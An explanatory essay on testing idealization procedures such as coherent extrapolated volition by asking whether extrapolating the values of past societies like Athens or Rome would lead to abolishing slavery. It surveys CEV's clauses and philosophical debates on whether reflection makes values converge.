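# Extrapolating the values of past societies as a test of idealization procedures

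## The thought experiment and where it comes from

Some proposals for very capable artificial intelligence would have it act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, instead of on what they want now. An idealization procedure is a rule that takes people's actual values and returns the values they would hold under those better conditions. Applying the rule to a given person or population is called extrapolation. The historical test is to apply an idealization procedure to a past society, in thought or by experiment, and judge the procedure by the values it returns.

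In the usual version, engineers in Athens in 400 BC, or in London in 1750, build an AI powerful enough to settle how people will live from then on. They instruct it to do what they would want on reflection. The question is whether slavery would end and whether women would get the same rights as men.

If the engineers had told the machine to carry out their stated values, it would have preserved slavery. Athenian citizens bought and sold slaves and kept women out of the assembly, and most of them took both practices for granted. London merchants of 1750 legally shipped Africans across the Atlantic by the thousand. Since an AI would presumably be better than any magistrate at resisting change, slavery might also have lasted past the point at which later generations would have given it up. This outcome is called value lock-in, which means that one period's values are fixed so that later people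 cannot revise them.

Idealization is meant to avoid the difficulty without anyone having to tell the Athenians the answer. Perhaps the slave-owner's approval of slavery rests on something he would abandon, such as a false belief about what slaves are capable of. Then an AI that acts on his corrected wishes would free the slaves, even though nobody programmed it to support abolition. Or perhaps his approval doesn't rest on anything he would abandon, and more knowledge would only make him a more efficient owner. People still argue about the thought experiment because neither possibility is absurd.

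### Coherent extrapolated volition

The argument centres on an idealization procedure called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), set out CEV as an aim and did not explain how to build such an AI. In a later reference article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he called it far too hard a goal for anyone's first attempt at an AI smarter than humans.

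The full definition has several clauses, and each changes the extrapolated person differently. The clause "knew more" covers cases where someone makes a request without knowing a relevant fact. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, the person fetching the drink brings lemonade, assuming the friend would have asked for it had he seen inside. In the 2004 paper, a man called Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A and his volition is for B.

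"Thought faster" covers cases in which a person learns no new facts. For example, someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, given another week to think, see and prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. The clause covers thinking better as well as longer, and it also applies to moral questions. A man bent on revenge against a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time.

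The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", deals with motives that people would disown. Someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of kindness. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. In the 2004 version, Fred means to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. This clause may offer much of the hope for Athens, since a slave-owner can hold ideals of justice or mercy that he does not live up to in his own household.

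Yudkowsky included "had grown up farther together" because people do not form their values alone. Two neighbours quarrelling over a hedge might each spend ten years perfecting the case against the other if kept apart, but come to want peace if they spent that time together. Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating the person someone would become in a padded cell, and wanted the AI to model how people interact, including the social pressures that make them kinder.

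The extrapolated wishes must then agree, but agreement in CEV depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one in 60 per cent. CEV also excludes any desire that the person who has it would want left out, before the calculation begins.

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the method was to collect the wishes of present and past people and extend the trend. He answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. In principle, one would add new knowledge to the model, let it think for a year, watch it grow up for fifty, and see what it then believed. Applying CEV to Athens is therefore different from forecasting what later Greeks came to believe. Yudkowsky later pointed out two reasons that a forecast would also be a poor substitute. The AI's presence would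 change the future it was trying to predict, and even without the AI, a civilization might have ruined its own judgment within a thousand years by clumsily modifying its members' brains.

Three further terms describe how an extrapolation can go wrong or lead far from a person's present views. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. For example, someone may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, with nothing knowable today that would settle whether he will. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he will not want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he does not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is today. At short distance, he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

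Spread, muddle and distance could all be large for an Athenian who faces the question of slavery. His final view might depend on which argument he met first. He might think it an outrage for Spartans to enslave him but natural for him to own a Thracian. Abolition would lie at least a medium distance from his present opinions. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI faced with too much spread and muddle to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess. CEV might therefore return no answer about slavery, which in practice would leave the slaves enslaved.

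Philosophers had a related idea long before 2004. A person is in reflective equilibrium, a term the political philosopher John Rawls made famous, when their principles and particular judgments fit together and further reflection changes neither. Someone who believes that every promise binds, and then considers a promise extorted at knifepoint, has to amend either the principle or the judgment. After enough of these changes, there may be nothing left to amend. CEV resembles an attempt to work out where this process would end for a whole population with better information and more time than any actual population has. The definition of reflective equilibrium leaves open whether people who start with different judgments end in the same place.

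### From unnoticed wrongs to a test

Yudkowsky brought slavery into the discussion to illustrate a worry about the present. In a passage on moral growth, he wrote that humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over a few thousand years, recalled how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and wondered whether people today will soon look like barbarians. He therefore thought an AI should extrapolate far enough to discover some practice that now seems "a normal and harmless institution", as slavery once did, but that people would come to regard as a crime against humanity. His candidates included sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages.

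The passage reasons from a known wrong in the past to unknown wrongs in the present. The historical test works in the opposite direction, by applying a present-day idealization procedure to a past society. Nobody can check whether a procedure has correctly identified today's X, because nobody knows what X is. But most people believe they know what X was for Athens, so they can ask whether the procedure would have identified it.

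The same paper contains a version of the problem in which the distance is cultural. Yudkowsky considers what al-Qaeda programmers should do if they set out to build a superintelligence and are technically brilliant and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. Telling them to adopt liberal values would be useless because they would refuse, just as an atheist would refuse their advice to implement the Qur'an. Yudkowsky looked for advice general enough to lead even people with abhorrent morals out of errors they could not see, and proposed to follow it himself. He thought each side would tell the other to extrapolate rather than trust its present self.

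In their essay *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined that the Greek mathematician Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed version of his society's moral code, including its acceptance of slavery. Making the mind change at random would not have helped, because most random changes in ethics are foolish. They asked what strategy Archimedes should have followed if nobody could tell him what in particular he was getting wrong. (*Archimedes's Chronophone* presents much the same puzzle as a telephone call to Syracuse that transmits ways of thinking but no conclusions.) They advised against trying to build a "super" version of what his civilization already took ethics to be, but left open how an AI with no more moral expertise than its maker could recognize later ethics as progress rather than drift.

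This puzzle for designers became a proposed test of a procedure in February 2015, when a participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* suggested running an implementation of CEV on historical human values to see whether it approached modern ones, "when not run all the way to convergence". The qualification is sensible because, if present-day people have unnoticed wrongs of their own, a complete extrapolation from Athens should go past modern values, and only a partial one should come near them. Others have gone further and asked that CEV give the same result from every period of history.

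In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used Rome to argue against value lock-in. He held that whoever first controls a powerful AI should use it to end the immediate danger, then hand the long-term future to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He suggested that readers who didn't see why it would be a tragedy for one modern society to lock in its values imagine that the Romans had done so 2,000 years ago. The example is effective against lock-in, at least for readers who agree that moral progress is real. It gives less support to another claim in the essay, that a well-designed process should reach the same outcome whoever starts it, because a reader can be glad that the Romans did not lock in their morals and still doubt that a Roman idealization procedure would have arrived at ours.

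### The general form

The test has four parts: an idealization procedure E, a past society S whose values go into E, the values E(S) that E returns, and a standard for judging E(S). The reading-group suggestion is to use modern values as the standard and to run E only part of the way. Another possible standard is the result of running E on people today.

The immediate reaction of S is a bad standard for judging the output, though a tempting one. Yudkowsky observed that Americans of 1800 would be horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists of the time would recoil from interracial marriage. He later imagined Greeks who build a CEV mechanism, look at its output and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they overrule it, they restore the values the procedure was meant to correct, but if they refuse to look, they may miss an obvious malfunction.

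People who discuss the test often confuse three questions that call for different kinds of evidence. The first is what E(S) would be. This is a factual question about the minds of Athenians and how E works, even if it is hard to settle. Historical records are relevant to it, and experiments might be, but a person's conviction that slavery is wrong is not.

The conviction does matter to what E(S) should be. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong whatever anyone believes will want any procedure worth using to return abolition. Someone who thinks of E as a way to find out what people would want may reply that a faithful E returns whatever the Athenians would endorse, even if it is unwelcome. Yudkowsky was drawn to both views. He admitted that the extrapolated majority of humanity might want something dreadful, and that he too would decline to help with certain wishes. But he refused to write inalienable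 rights into the procedure, because fixing the result in advance would make the exercise "a farce". His safeguard was a person who could switch the AI off but not steer it.

Neither result for Athens would settle whether E works for people today. If E returns abolition, it has detected one wrong that the Athenians did not notice, but it may miss others. If it returns slavery, E may be a poor procedure, or the Athenians may have lacked some starting value that people now have, in which case E could fail for them and still work for us. How much the result shows also depends on how many procedures the designer tried. Yudkowsky would allow programmers about three attempts at a procedure whose results they could accept, and regarded searching through the options for one that suited them as gerrymandering. A designer who adjusts E until it returns abolition for Athens deserves the same suspicion.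 After enough adjustments, the result mostly reflects the designer's own opposition to slavery and is little evidence of whether E would detect a moral error that the designer shares.

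## The view that a sound procedure reaches abolition from any starting society

On one view, an idealization procedure is sound only if it returns abolition and equal rights for every starting society. People can hold this view without a complete theory of ethics, as long as they are surer that slavery was wrong than that a particular definition of "better informed" or "longer reflection" is correct, and most people are. If a new thermometer reads 20 degrees in melting ice, we conclude that the thermometer is faulty. Similarly, if a procedure gives the Athenians every relevant fact and unlimited time to think and still returns slavery, it seems reasonable to conclude that the procedure is faulty.

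Slavery also seems to have depended on the kind of error that idealization is meant to remove. Slave-owners profited from it, rarely had to listen to slaves, and held convenient beliefs about them. It is hard to think of a wrong that a procedure would correct if it could not correct slavery.

Another reason is that people today know no more about their own unnoticed wrongs than the Athenians knew about theirs. If a procedure would have failed in Athens, anyone who wants to use it now has to explain why it would work this time. They cannot just say that modern values are a better starting point, because the Athenians would have said the same of their own values.

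### What the requirement means for CEV

In the 2015 online discussion that gave rise to the historical test, one participant applied the requirement to CEV. He argued that if CEV returns different values when it starts from people of different periods, then either CEV doesn't work or human values are too incoherent for it to be worth trying. If the results for Athens and the present differ, CEV may have failed to remove the local mistakes of one or both periods. Or it may have removed them all and found little that both populations would want. In that case, an AI cannot simply act on what humanity would want, because the answer depends on when someone switches the AI on.

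Another participant replied that morality might accumulate commitments by accident, so CEV could serve people today well even if it would have served earlier people badly. The first participant answered that CEV is worse than doing nothing if history without it turned out better than CEV would have from the same early date. Suppose the Athenians had run CEV and its output had been permanent slavery. Without CEV, slavery lasted more than two thousand years and then became illegal almost everywhere, so by modern standards the Athenians should not have run it.

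Both claims are conditional, so someone who expects the results to match can accept both and keep CEV, while someone who doubts that they would match can use the claims as reasons to reject it.

Requiring exactly the same result from every starting society is probably too strict. Another participant in the discussion guessed that most of the outcome would be similar wherever CEV started, with between 2 and 20 per cent depending on historical circumstance. That much variation might be tolerable if it affects only festivals and forms of address, but not if it affects whether slavery is accepted.

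The comparison with unaided history is harder to answer, though it relies on hindsight. History did lead to abolition, but an Athenian deciding whether to run CEV would have had to consider all the ways it might go, including some in which slavery spread. The alternative to running CEV may also be different today. Soares rejects doing nothing because he expects that someone would then destroy the world with AI, and a flawed CEV could be better than that. But the comparison still counts against running CEV when it is safe to wait.

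### Romans and slave-owners

Some people expect CEV to meet the requirement. Soares's essay gave locking in Roman values as an example of a tragedy, but one commenter was happy to lock them in as long as the AI extrapolated them first. The commenter expected the result to differ little from extrapolating the values of a much broader group, but admitted that convergence raised problems of superhuman difficulty. On this view, Romans who locked in their unextrapolated values would be like a five-year-old making a binding career choice.

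Another commenter objected that the later history of Rome is no evidence for this. If one country conquers another, the descendants of the conquered may hold the conqueror's values a century later, but their ancestors might never have reached those values by thinking. The objection is correct. People in Rome now condemn slavery, but that is little evidence of what a Roman of 2,000 years ago would have concluded on reflection.

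Whether the Roman and modern results match also depends on what the procedure takes from each mind. A third commenter read CEV as extracting a decision procedure that nearly all humans share and improving it by its own standards. A Roman and a modern Londoner would then supply almost the same input, so similar results would be unsurprising. Similar results are much less certain if the procedure starts from each person's particular values. The commenter acknowledged that his reading added details that the original texts lack. Under this reading, the procedure also may not return what a person would want, because it ignores everything distinctive about them.

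In a footnote to *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares suggested another route to agreement. He guessed that running CEV on him alone would give nearly the same result as running it on humanity, perhaps because his extrapolated volition would choose to run humanity's. But he also said he cares about fairness and about humanity's ability to choose its own future. A Roman general would hand the decision to humanity this way only if reflection first gave him similar concerns.

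In a separate discussion of nineteenth-century slave-owners who valued white supremacy as an end in itself, one participant argued that their extrapolated values could remain racist only if the facts supported racism or if their basic norms of rationality were radically unlike ours. For example, they might not care whether their moral intuitions were consistent, or might give no weight to intuitions that involve empathy. He added that if no experience or training could have changed a slave-owner's mind, it would be puzzling that society got rid of the slave-owners' ideas so quickly.

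A third possibility is that a slave-owner could reason consistently, make no mistake of fact and feel some empathy for his slaves, yet still care more about his own rank. The participant also counted giving weight to empathy as a norm of rationality. If being rational already includes caring about other people's suffering, it is unsurprising that rational people oppose slavery, because much of the answer is built into the procedure. The speed of the change is also weak evidence, because slavery in the United States ended in a civil war. Another participant expected slave-owners' extrapolated ethics to reject slavery, because the historical arguments for slavery seemed poor, but would not have been very surprised by the opposite result.

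### Strong and weak convergence

These predictions differ in how much agreement they require. Strong convergence means every starting society ends with identical values, so E(S) = E(T) for any two societies S and T. Weak convergence means every E(S) rejects slavery and includes certain basic rights, whatever else it contains. In the comments on Soares's essay, one of his defenders expected people to agree on whether enslaving others is bad, and to agree less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. He thought disagreement about ice cream hardly mattered, because an AI could let people live different lives.

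Strong convergence does not by itself imply abolition, because every society might converge on values that permit slavery. One also has to assume that some society, such as our own, would reject slavery after full reflection. Most people find that assumption easy to believe.

### Would fully rational people want the same things?

The philosopher Michael Smith defended a version of strong convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He wanted to explain how morality could be objective and also give people reasons to act, so he proposed that a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of that person would want it done. This version has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes finding means to ends and imagining the options vividly, but the main part is making one's desires coherent and unified. The result is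 much like reflective equilibrium, with desires among the things that have to fit together.

People can have coherent desires and still want very different things. If that remained true of fully rational people, what someone had reason to do would depend on their initial desires, and morality would not be objective in Smith's sense. He therefore held that there are reasons that don't depend on those initial desires only if all fully rational agents would converge in what they want. He thought there were grounds to expect this, because moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped settle entrenched disagreements in the past. Smith thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reasoning alone can establish.

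In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) described how he had thought convergence would happen. A rational person who comes to believe that something is desirable also comes to desire it, so an argument that changes the belief changes the desire. An Athenian who lost an argument about slavery would eventually stop wanting slaves. Smith expected more people to be in a position to reason well as religious thinking declined and critical thinking improved.

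He did not expect rational people to share the same tastes. If one person prefers beer and another prefers wine, each preference is part of that person's circumstances. The beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to visit the wine bar if he preferred wine.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, thought this a good way to deal with tastes but pointed out that people also have ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy it. People can hold a personal ideal in the same way, such as dressing fashionably, without thinking that everyone must share it. Full convergence therefore requires rational people to agree on which preferences are only tastes and to share all their ideals. For example, an Athenian might want to die in battle even if he lost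 the wish for glory. For full convergence, reflection would have to lead him to give up this ideal or lead everyone else to adopt it.

Sobel also rejected Smith's inference from past moral agreement. Many of the arguments that produced this agreement contained factual and logical errors. Often the audience was in no position to object, or already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary and education, and some speakers persuaded people for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. Much of the agreement also relied on religious authority. Smith would need a series of cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning. Abolition in Britain and the United States is a doubtful example, since many people on both sides read the same Bible and lived under the same laws.

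Smith's requirement is also hard to meet, because everyone has to converge. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* uses Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal to argue that Smith had not dealt with people who might still disagree.

Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, followed Sobel and asked where correct deliberation would lead people with different starting desires. Two people who care about their friends but not about strangers might look for a relevant difference between the two groups, find none, and come to care about everyone. But a person who wants others to flourish and a person who wants others to suffer could both make their desires coherent and still disagree as much as before. Perhaps no human wants suffering for its own sake, but then agreement would depend on a lucky fact about human nature, and deliberation alone would not guarantee it.

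This objection damages Smith's theory, which requires all possible rational beings to converge, more than it damages the historical test, which covers only human societies. If human nature happens to lead every society to reject slavery after reflection, the procedure reaches abolition from Athens, London or any other human society.

Hubin's article makes two further points that also apply to humans. The first is that reflection might increase disagreement. A person who wants slightly higher taxes on the rich than his neighbour does could end up wanting a radically equal society, while the neighbour ends up wanting no redistribution at all. The second is that reflection might lead from one starting point to several results. Hubin called one set of desires an admissible successor of another if someone could move from the old set to the new by correcting beliefs and deliberating without rational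 error. He thought it almost certain that some sets of desires have more than one admissible successor. If so, "what the Athenians would want on reflection" may have no single answer, and strong convergence fails even for one society.

### Smith's later argument

Smith now regards his 1994 defence of convergence as a failure. He illustrated the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each reflects carefully, considers the other's premises and finds reasons to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon concludes that morality consists of principles people could agree on. At least one must have started from bad premises if there is a truth for both to find. But Smith could not say whose premises were bad without already knowing what was desirable, which convergence was supposed to establish.

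Smith replaced the argument with one about what it is to be an agent. An agent forms beliefs and acts to satisfy desires, and some agents do this better than others. In Smith's account, an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do in a wide range of circumstances. Its own later desires or other people could prevent this. Smith concluded that ideal agents must want everyone to have the capacity to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere when others use that capacity. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), he derived two moral principles from this approach, one resembling a duty and the other a concern for good consequences.

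If the argument works, it counts heavily against slavery, since owning a person involves constant interference of this kind. It also addresses the obvious alternative for an Athenian, getting what he wants by dominating others. Smith replied that domination is fragile, because the agent succeeds only while he remains more powerful than the others. He would be more secure if everyone wanted to help and not interfere.

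A slave-owner could accept the point about fragility and still ask why it should make him irrational. He may prefer a large household now to greater security in circumstances that will probably never arise. Smith answers that an agent who lacks the desires to help and not to interfere is open to criticism as an agent. This might be true, but a procedure that only added knowledge and time would not necessarily produce those desires. The designer would have to include them in the definition of an ideal person, which would make the procedure less neutral about what people end up wanting.

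### Pressure from people whose interests are ignored

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton gave a reason to expect moral change even if slave-owners don't reflect further. He defined what is rational from a social point of view as what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. A society that neglects a group's interests departs from this standard and risks unrest. If the group can organize and find allies, it can press the society to take its interests into account, and the society's norms may then move closer to the standard.

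Even if everyone at first thinks the society just, neglect may lower morale and weaken the authorities before anyone's moral opinions change. People who rebel may only want to recover customary privileges taken from them, but their rebellion may help create a society that gives them more than they had before. Railton's examples include revolts against the feudal system and movements for the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining.

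If every society neglects some people and those people push back, societies with very different values could change in a similar direction. But Railton did not think this was inevitable. People may grow up without learning to want what is in their interest, be too scattered to organize, or face overwhelming repression. He noted that plantation slavery in the Americas arose late in world history and lasted hundreds of years. He also thought progress on slavery and the inequality of men and women was likely to be slow, because one side has so much more power to harm the other. He claimed only that, in the long run and under some conditions, societies would unevenly come to include the interests of groups that can mobilize.

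The account therefore supports the claim that pressure against slavery recurs better than it supports the claim that reflection would end slavery. The pressure comes largely from the slaves, so a procedure that gave Athenian citizens more facts and let each of them think alone would leave it out. CEV might include some of it through the clause "had grown up farther together", if the AI modelled the slaves and their resistance as well as the citizens. Even then, the citizens might give way because they feared a revolt, without changing their values.

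### What agreement on slavery would require

Weak convergence can hold despite much of the disagreement that rules out strong convergence. Athenian values can have ten admissible successors, as long as all ten reject slavery. Athenians and Londoners can also keep different ideals and gods. But each starting society must have some value that counts against slavery, reflection must extend that value to the people the society enslaves, and the value must then outweigh whatever the society's members gain from owning them.

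The value probably exists, since most people care about somebody and would hate to be slaves themselves. One proposed way to extend it uses consistency. A man believes that his children would still matter if he forgot them. Their value therefore doesn't depend on his knowing them, so he should accept that strangers' children matter too. But he could reply, without obvious inconsistency, that his children matter to him and other people's children matter to other people. It also wouldn't be obviously inconsistent for him to dread slavery for himself without opposing it in general, as someone can dread prison without wanting to abolish prisons.

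Better knowledge of what slaves suffer might not be enough either. Many Romans were former slaves or descendants of slaves, and Roman soldiers risked enslavement if captured. They knew a great deal about slavery, yet few seem to have concluded that nobody should own slaves. To change their minds, reflection would probably have had to correct something else, such as their beliefs about who deserved to be enslaved or their failure to imagine a society that could do without slaves.

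Equal rights for women would require a separate argument. Many opponents of slavery believed that no person should own another but still thought husbands should govern their wives. Reflection might therefore lead an Athenian citizen to free his slaves without leading him to support votes for women.

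## The view that the result depends on where extrapolation starts

A procedure that supplies every relevant fact and corrects every mistake in reasoning could still produce a defence of slavery if the members of the starting society valued hierarchy for its own sake and kept valuing it however much they learned. Smith once argued that fully rational people would converge, and the participant who wanted CEV to give the same result from every period hoped for something similar. People who doubt such convergence expect the starting values to have a large effect on the result.

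### The coherent Caligula and the coherent slaveholder

The standard example in philosophy is Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor remembered for his brutality. Sharon Street used the example in defending her own theory of value. This Caligula wants other people to suffer. He is right about all the facts, his values fit together and he makes no errors of logic, so an idealization procedure would not change his values.

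Street holds that a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that he has it survives scrutiny from the standpoint of his other judgments about reasons. Caligula's judgment that he has a reason to torture people survives because none of his other judgments counts against it. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on Street's article of the same name, describes how philosophers react to him. Kantians think nobody could be like this, because anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to certain values, such as respect for human dignity. Humeans, including Street, think he is possible and would have a reason to torture. In Street's view, people share reasons only because their starting values and circumstances happen to be alike. Moral realists, who believe that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, think Caligula is possible but would be wrong to act on his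 values.

If the Kantians are right, and if respect for human dignity rules out slavery, extrapolation from any society should lead to abolition. Humeans have no such guarantee, and realists may not have one either, even if they are certain that slavery is wrong. A realist could reply that the procedure should supply moral facts, including the wrongness of slavery. But then the designer would have to know those facts already or build an AI that could discover them, and there would be little need to extrapolate the Athenians' values.

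Most slave-owners probably did not want suffering for its own sake, so Caligula is a poor model for them. A closer parallel is a man who values rank. He thinks a city is better in itself when some people command and others obey. He knows that his slaves are as intelligent as he is, that they suffer terribly when he sells their children, and that he could run his estate with hired labour. None of this changes his mind, because he never believed that slavery was good for the slaves or necessary for running the estate.

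This slaveholder needs several premises. He must value hierarchy in itself, since a man who values it only as a means to wealth or order can learn of better means. His rule for deciding whom to enslave cannot rest on a false belief, such as that some peoples are naturally unable to govern themselves, but it could rest on the claim that his city defeated them in war, which may be true. If he offers the rule as a principle and not just a preference, he must accept that a victorious enemy could rightly enslave him. Rank must matter more to him than any sympathy he feels for his slaves, even after he has imagined their lives in full detail. He must also be content to be this sort of person, or CEV's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" might remove his desire for hierarchy. These premises do not contradict each other, and it is hard to see what fact would refute them.

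It is much less clear that real slave-owners held them. The best-known defenders of slavery relied heavily on factual claims. Aristotle wrote that some people are slaves by nature because they lack the capacity to deliberate. James Henry Hammond, a senator from South Carolina, argued in 1858 that every society needs a class of people to do its menial work. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that its government rested on the inequality of the races and compared this supposed truth to the discoveries of Galileo and Harvey. A procedure that corrected such beliefs would remove much of the case these men made for slavery.

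They might have found another argument for slavery, though, as people often do when they profit from the conclusion. Some defenders of slavery did not rely on a belief in natural inferiority. The Roman jurist Florentinus defined slavery as an institution of the law of nations that subjects one person to another's ownership "contrary to nature", and Roman law still enforced it. Florentinus comes closer than Stephens to the coherent slaveholder. But the Romans may have tolerated slavery because they could not picture a society without it, and a good idealization procedure might remove that limitation.

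Street doubts that any actual person could be a coherent Caligula, because such a person's beliefs and values would have to be in perfect harmony. This is less reassuring when an idealization procedure is meant to produce that harmony. A real slave-owner is inconsistent. He weeps in the theatre over the captive women of Troy, then goes home and flogs his cook. He could become consistent by extending his pity to the cook or by deciding that his tears were foolish, and the demand for consistency doesn't favour either. Street's theory has trouble even with the man as he is. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises the problem that, on her account, a person who makes conflicting judgments seems to have no reason for any of his options. The slave-owner would then have no reason either to free the cook or to keep him.

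Street also points out that Caligula's reason to torture gives the rest of us no reason to join in. We can condemn him and would be entitled to stop him. Similarly, nobody today would have to approve of slavery just because E(S) included it. But this would not help the slaves in S. If a powerful AI were carrying out the slaveholder's extrapolated values, there might be nobody left who could stop it.

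### Starting points that reflection cannot repair

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a similar argument about reflective equilibrium in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagined someone one of whose considered judgments is that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He could follow the method perfectly, adjusting his principles and his other judgments until everything fitted, and still end up with an unreasonable view. Kelly and McGrath concluded that careful reflection is not enough, because the judgments a person begins with also have to be reasonable. Street would say that this person, if he were fully coherent, had the reason he thought he had, so the method would not correct him on her view either.

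One reply is that Rawls's method excludes judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from a particular answer. Someone who thinks people ought to use the method should therefore not recommend a way of life in which everyone is constantly afraid, because nobody could then use the method. A morality of random killing might fail for this reason.

The reply works less well for slavery, because a slave society can keep its slaves in fear while their masters have time to reflect calmly. Excluding people who stand to gain is more promising, since it rules out slave-owners' opinions of slavery. But slaves stand to gain from abolition, and poor citizens who own no slaves still gain from having a class of people beneath them. Excluding all of these groups would leave hardly anyone in Athens to judge slavery, while a designer who excludes only the owners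 has already taken a side on whether slavery is wrong.

### The many people someone could become

A person may also have more than one idealized self, as Hubin's point about admissible successors suggests. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. He says this has been roughly his best guess about the nature of value, though several problems with it bother him.

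One problem is indeterminacy, because different ways of idealizing a person's values may give different results. An Athenian might study philosophy for a century, live for a year in every city on the Mediterranean, or run a thousand copies of himself that argue with one another. Perhaps studying philosophy would bring out his pride, while living abroad would bring out his pity. Both resulting selves would be better informed than he is now, and it is unclear why either self's values should be decisive.

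Another problem is circularity. If the Athenian chose the kind of reflection that seemed best to him, he would be relying on the values that reflection was supposed to improve. He could let his idealized self choose instead, but different kinds of reflection could produce different idealized selves, so he would first have to choose among them.

Carlsmith also imagines a vastly enhanced version of himself, galaxy Joe, and supposes that he can create either galaxy Joe's favourite world or a world of happy puppies. The puppies seem to him a fairly safe choice, because he can see their appeal. Similarly, an Athenian might think it fairly safe to keep Athens as it is, rather than choose a city without slaves that an enhanced Athenian recommended for reasons he couldn't follow.

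A reader of the essay suggested idealizing in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next. The early steps might be as simple as removing the danger of war. Small steps make a sudden leap to alien values less likely, but the starting point still matters. Athenian citizens would probably approve a step that gave them more leisure to debate each other while their slaves did the work, and this would give still more influence to the people whose views most needed correcting. The reader acknowledged that early steps can change the balance of power within a group, and that even the simplest depends on value judgments.

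Carlsmith, when asked how far people would agree after reflection, called this an empirical question and guessed that the results would be fairly sensitive to where each person began. His essay concludes that idealized values cannot be the authoritative standard some people hope for without strong empirical assumptions. In his view, people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much to defer to various hypothetical selves. If Carlsmith is right, "what the Athenians would want on reflection" is partly for the Athenians to decide, and they might decide badly.

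### If history settled the question by accident

The starting point could also matter even if there are no coherent villains. In the 2015 discussion of CEV, the participant who suggested that morality might accumulate commitments by accident described a simple model. At time 0, people have no morality. At time 1, they decide that death is bad, and every later morality keeps that decision. At time 2, they decide that pleasure is good and keep that too. The participant called these permanent commitments invariants and supposed that nobody could have predicted most of them.

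Suppose that five yes-or-no questions are still open on the starting date, and that a fair coin toss determines how each is settled in history and a separate toss determines how it is settled in the extrapolation. The two results match on any one question with probability 1/2, and on all five with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent. If slavery and the rights of women are among the five, the extrapolation matches the present on slavery half the time and on both a quarter of the time. A mismatch would be no evidence against the procedure, because there was no right answer that could be found through more knowledge or better reasoning.

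These figures depend heavily on the coins being fair. If history and reflection each had an independent 90 per cent chance of producing a yes to each question, their answers would match on any one question with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all five about 37 per cent of the time. If the same arguments influenced both, matching answers would be more likely still. The model explains how a good procedure could fail in Athens, but it is not evidence that abolition was an accident. People who attribute abolition to moral argument or to economic change would deny that it was a coin toss.

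People in the model want to keep all the past accidents that produced their morality, but they may not particularly care how the remaining open questions turn out. They would regard the results of applying CEV to people from an earlier period as very bad, and so would their descendants, who keep the same commitments. But CEV applied to their own generation would work well by their standards. The participant concluded that anyone who implements CEV in such a world should apply it to the people of their own time.

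### How much of the result might vary

The guess that 2 to 20 per cent of the outcome depends on the period lies between the fair coins and full convergence. The participant who made it gave no calculation and did not say what the percentage measured. If it is a share of moral questions, slavery may fall within it even though the share is small, because the starting point probably matters mostly for questions on which periods disagree, and slavery is an obvious example.

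In an earlier exchange about CEV, two other people made more extreme predictions. One expected modern Westerners to hate the CEV of Europeans alive in 1300. The other thought extrapolation would supply most of the content, so ancient Greeks and modern people would give nearly the same result. One argument for the second view is that CEV models how people influence each other as they grow, and social and technological change did lead from Greek values to modern ones. The argument depends on history taking much the same course if it ran again, which is hard to believe. Social change can also make people worse.

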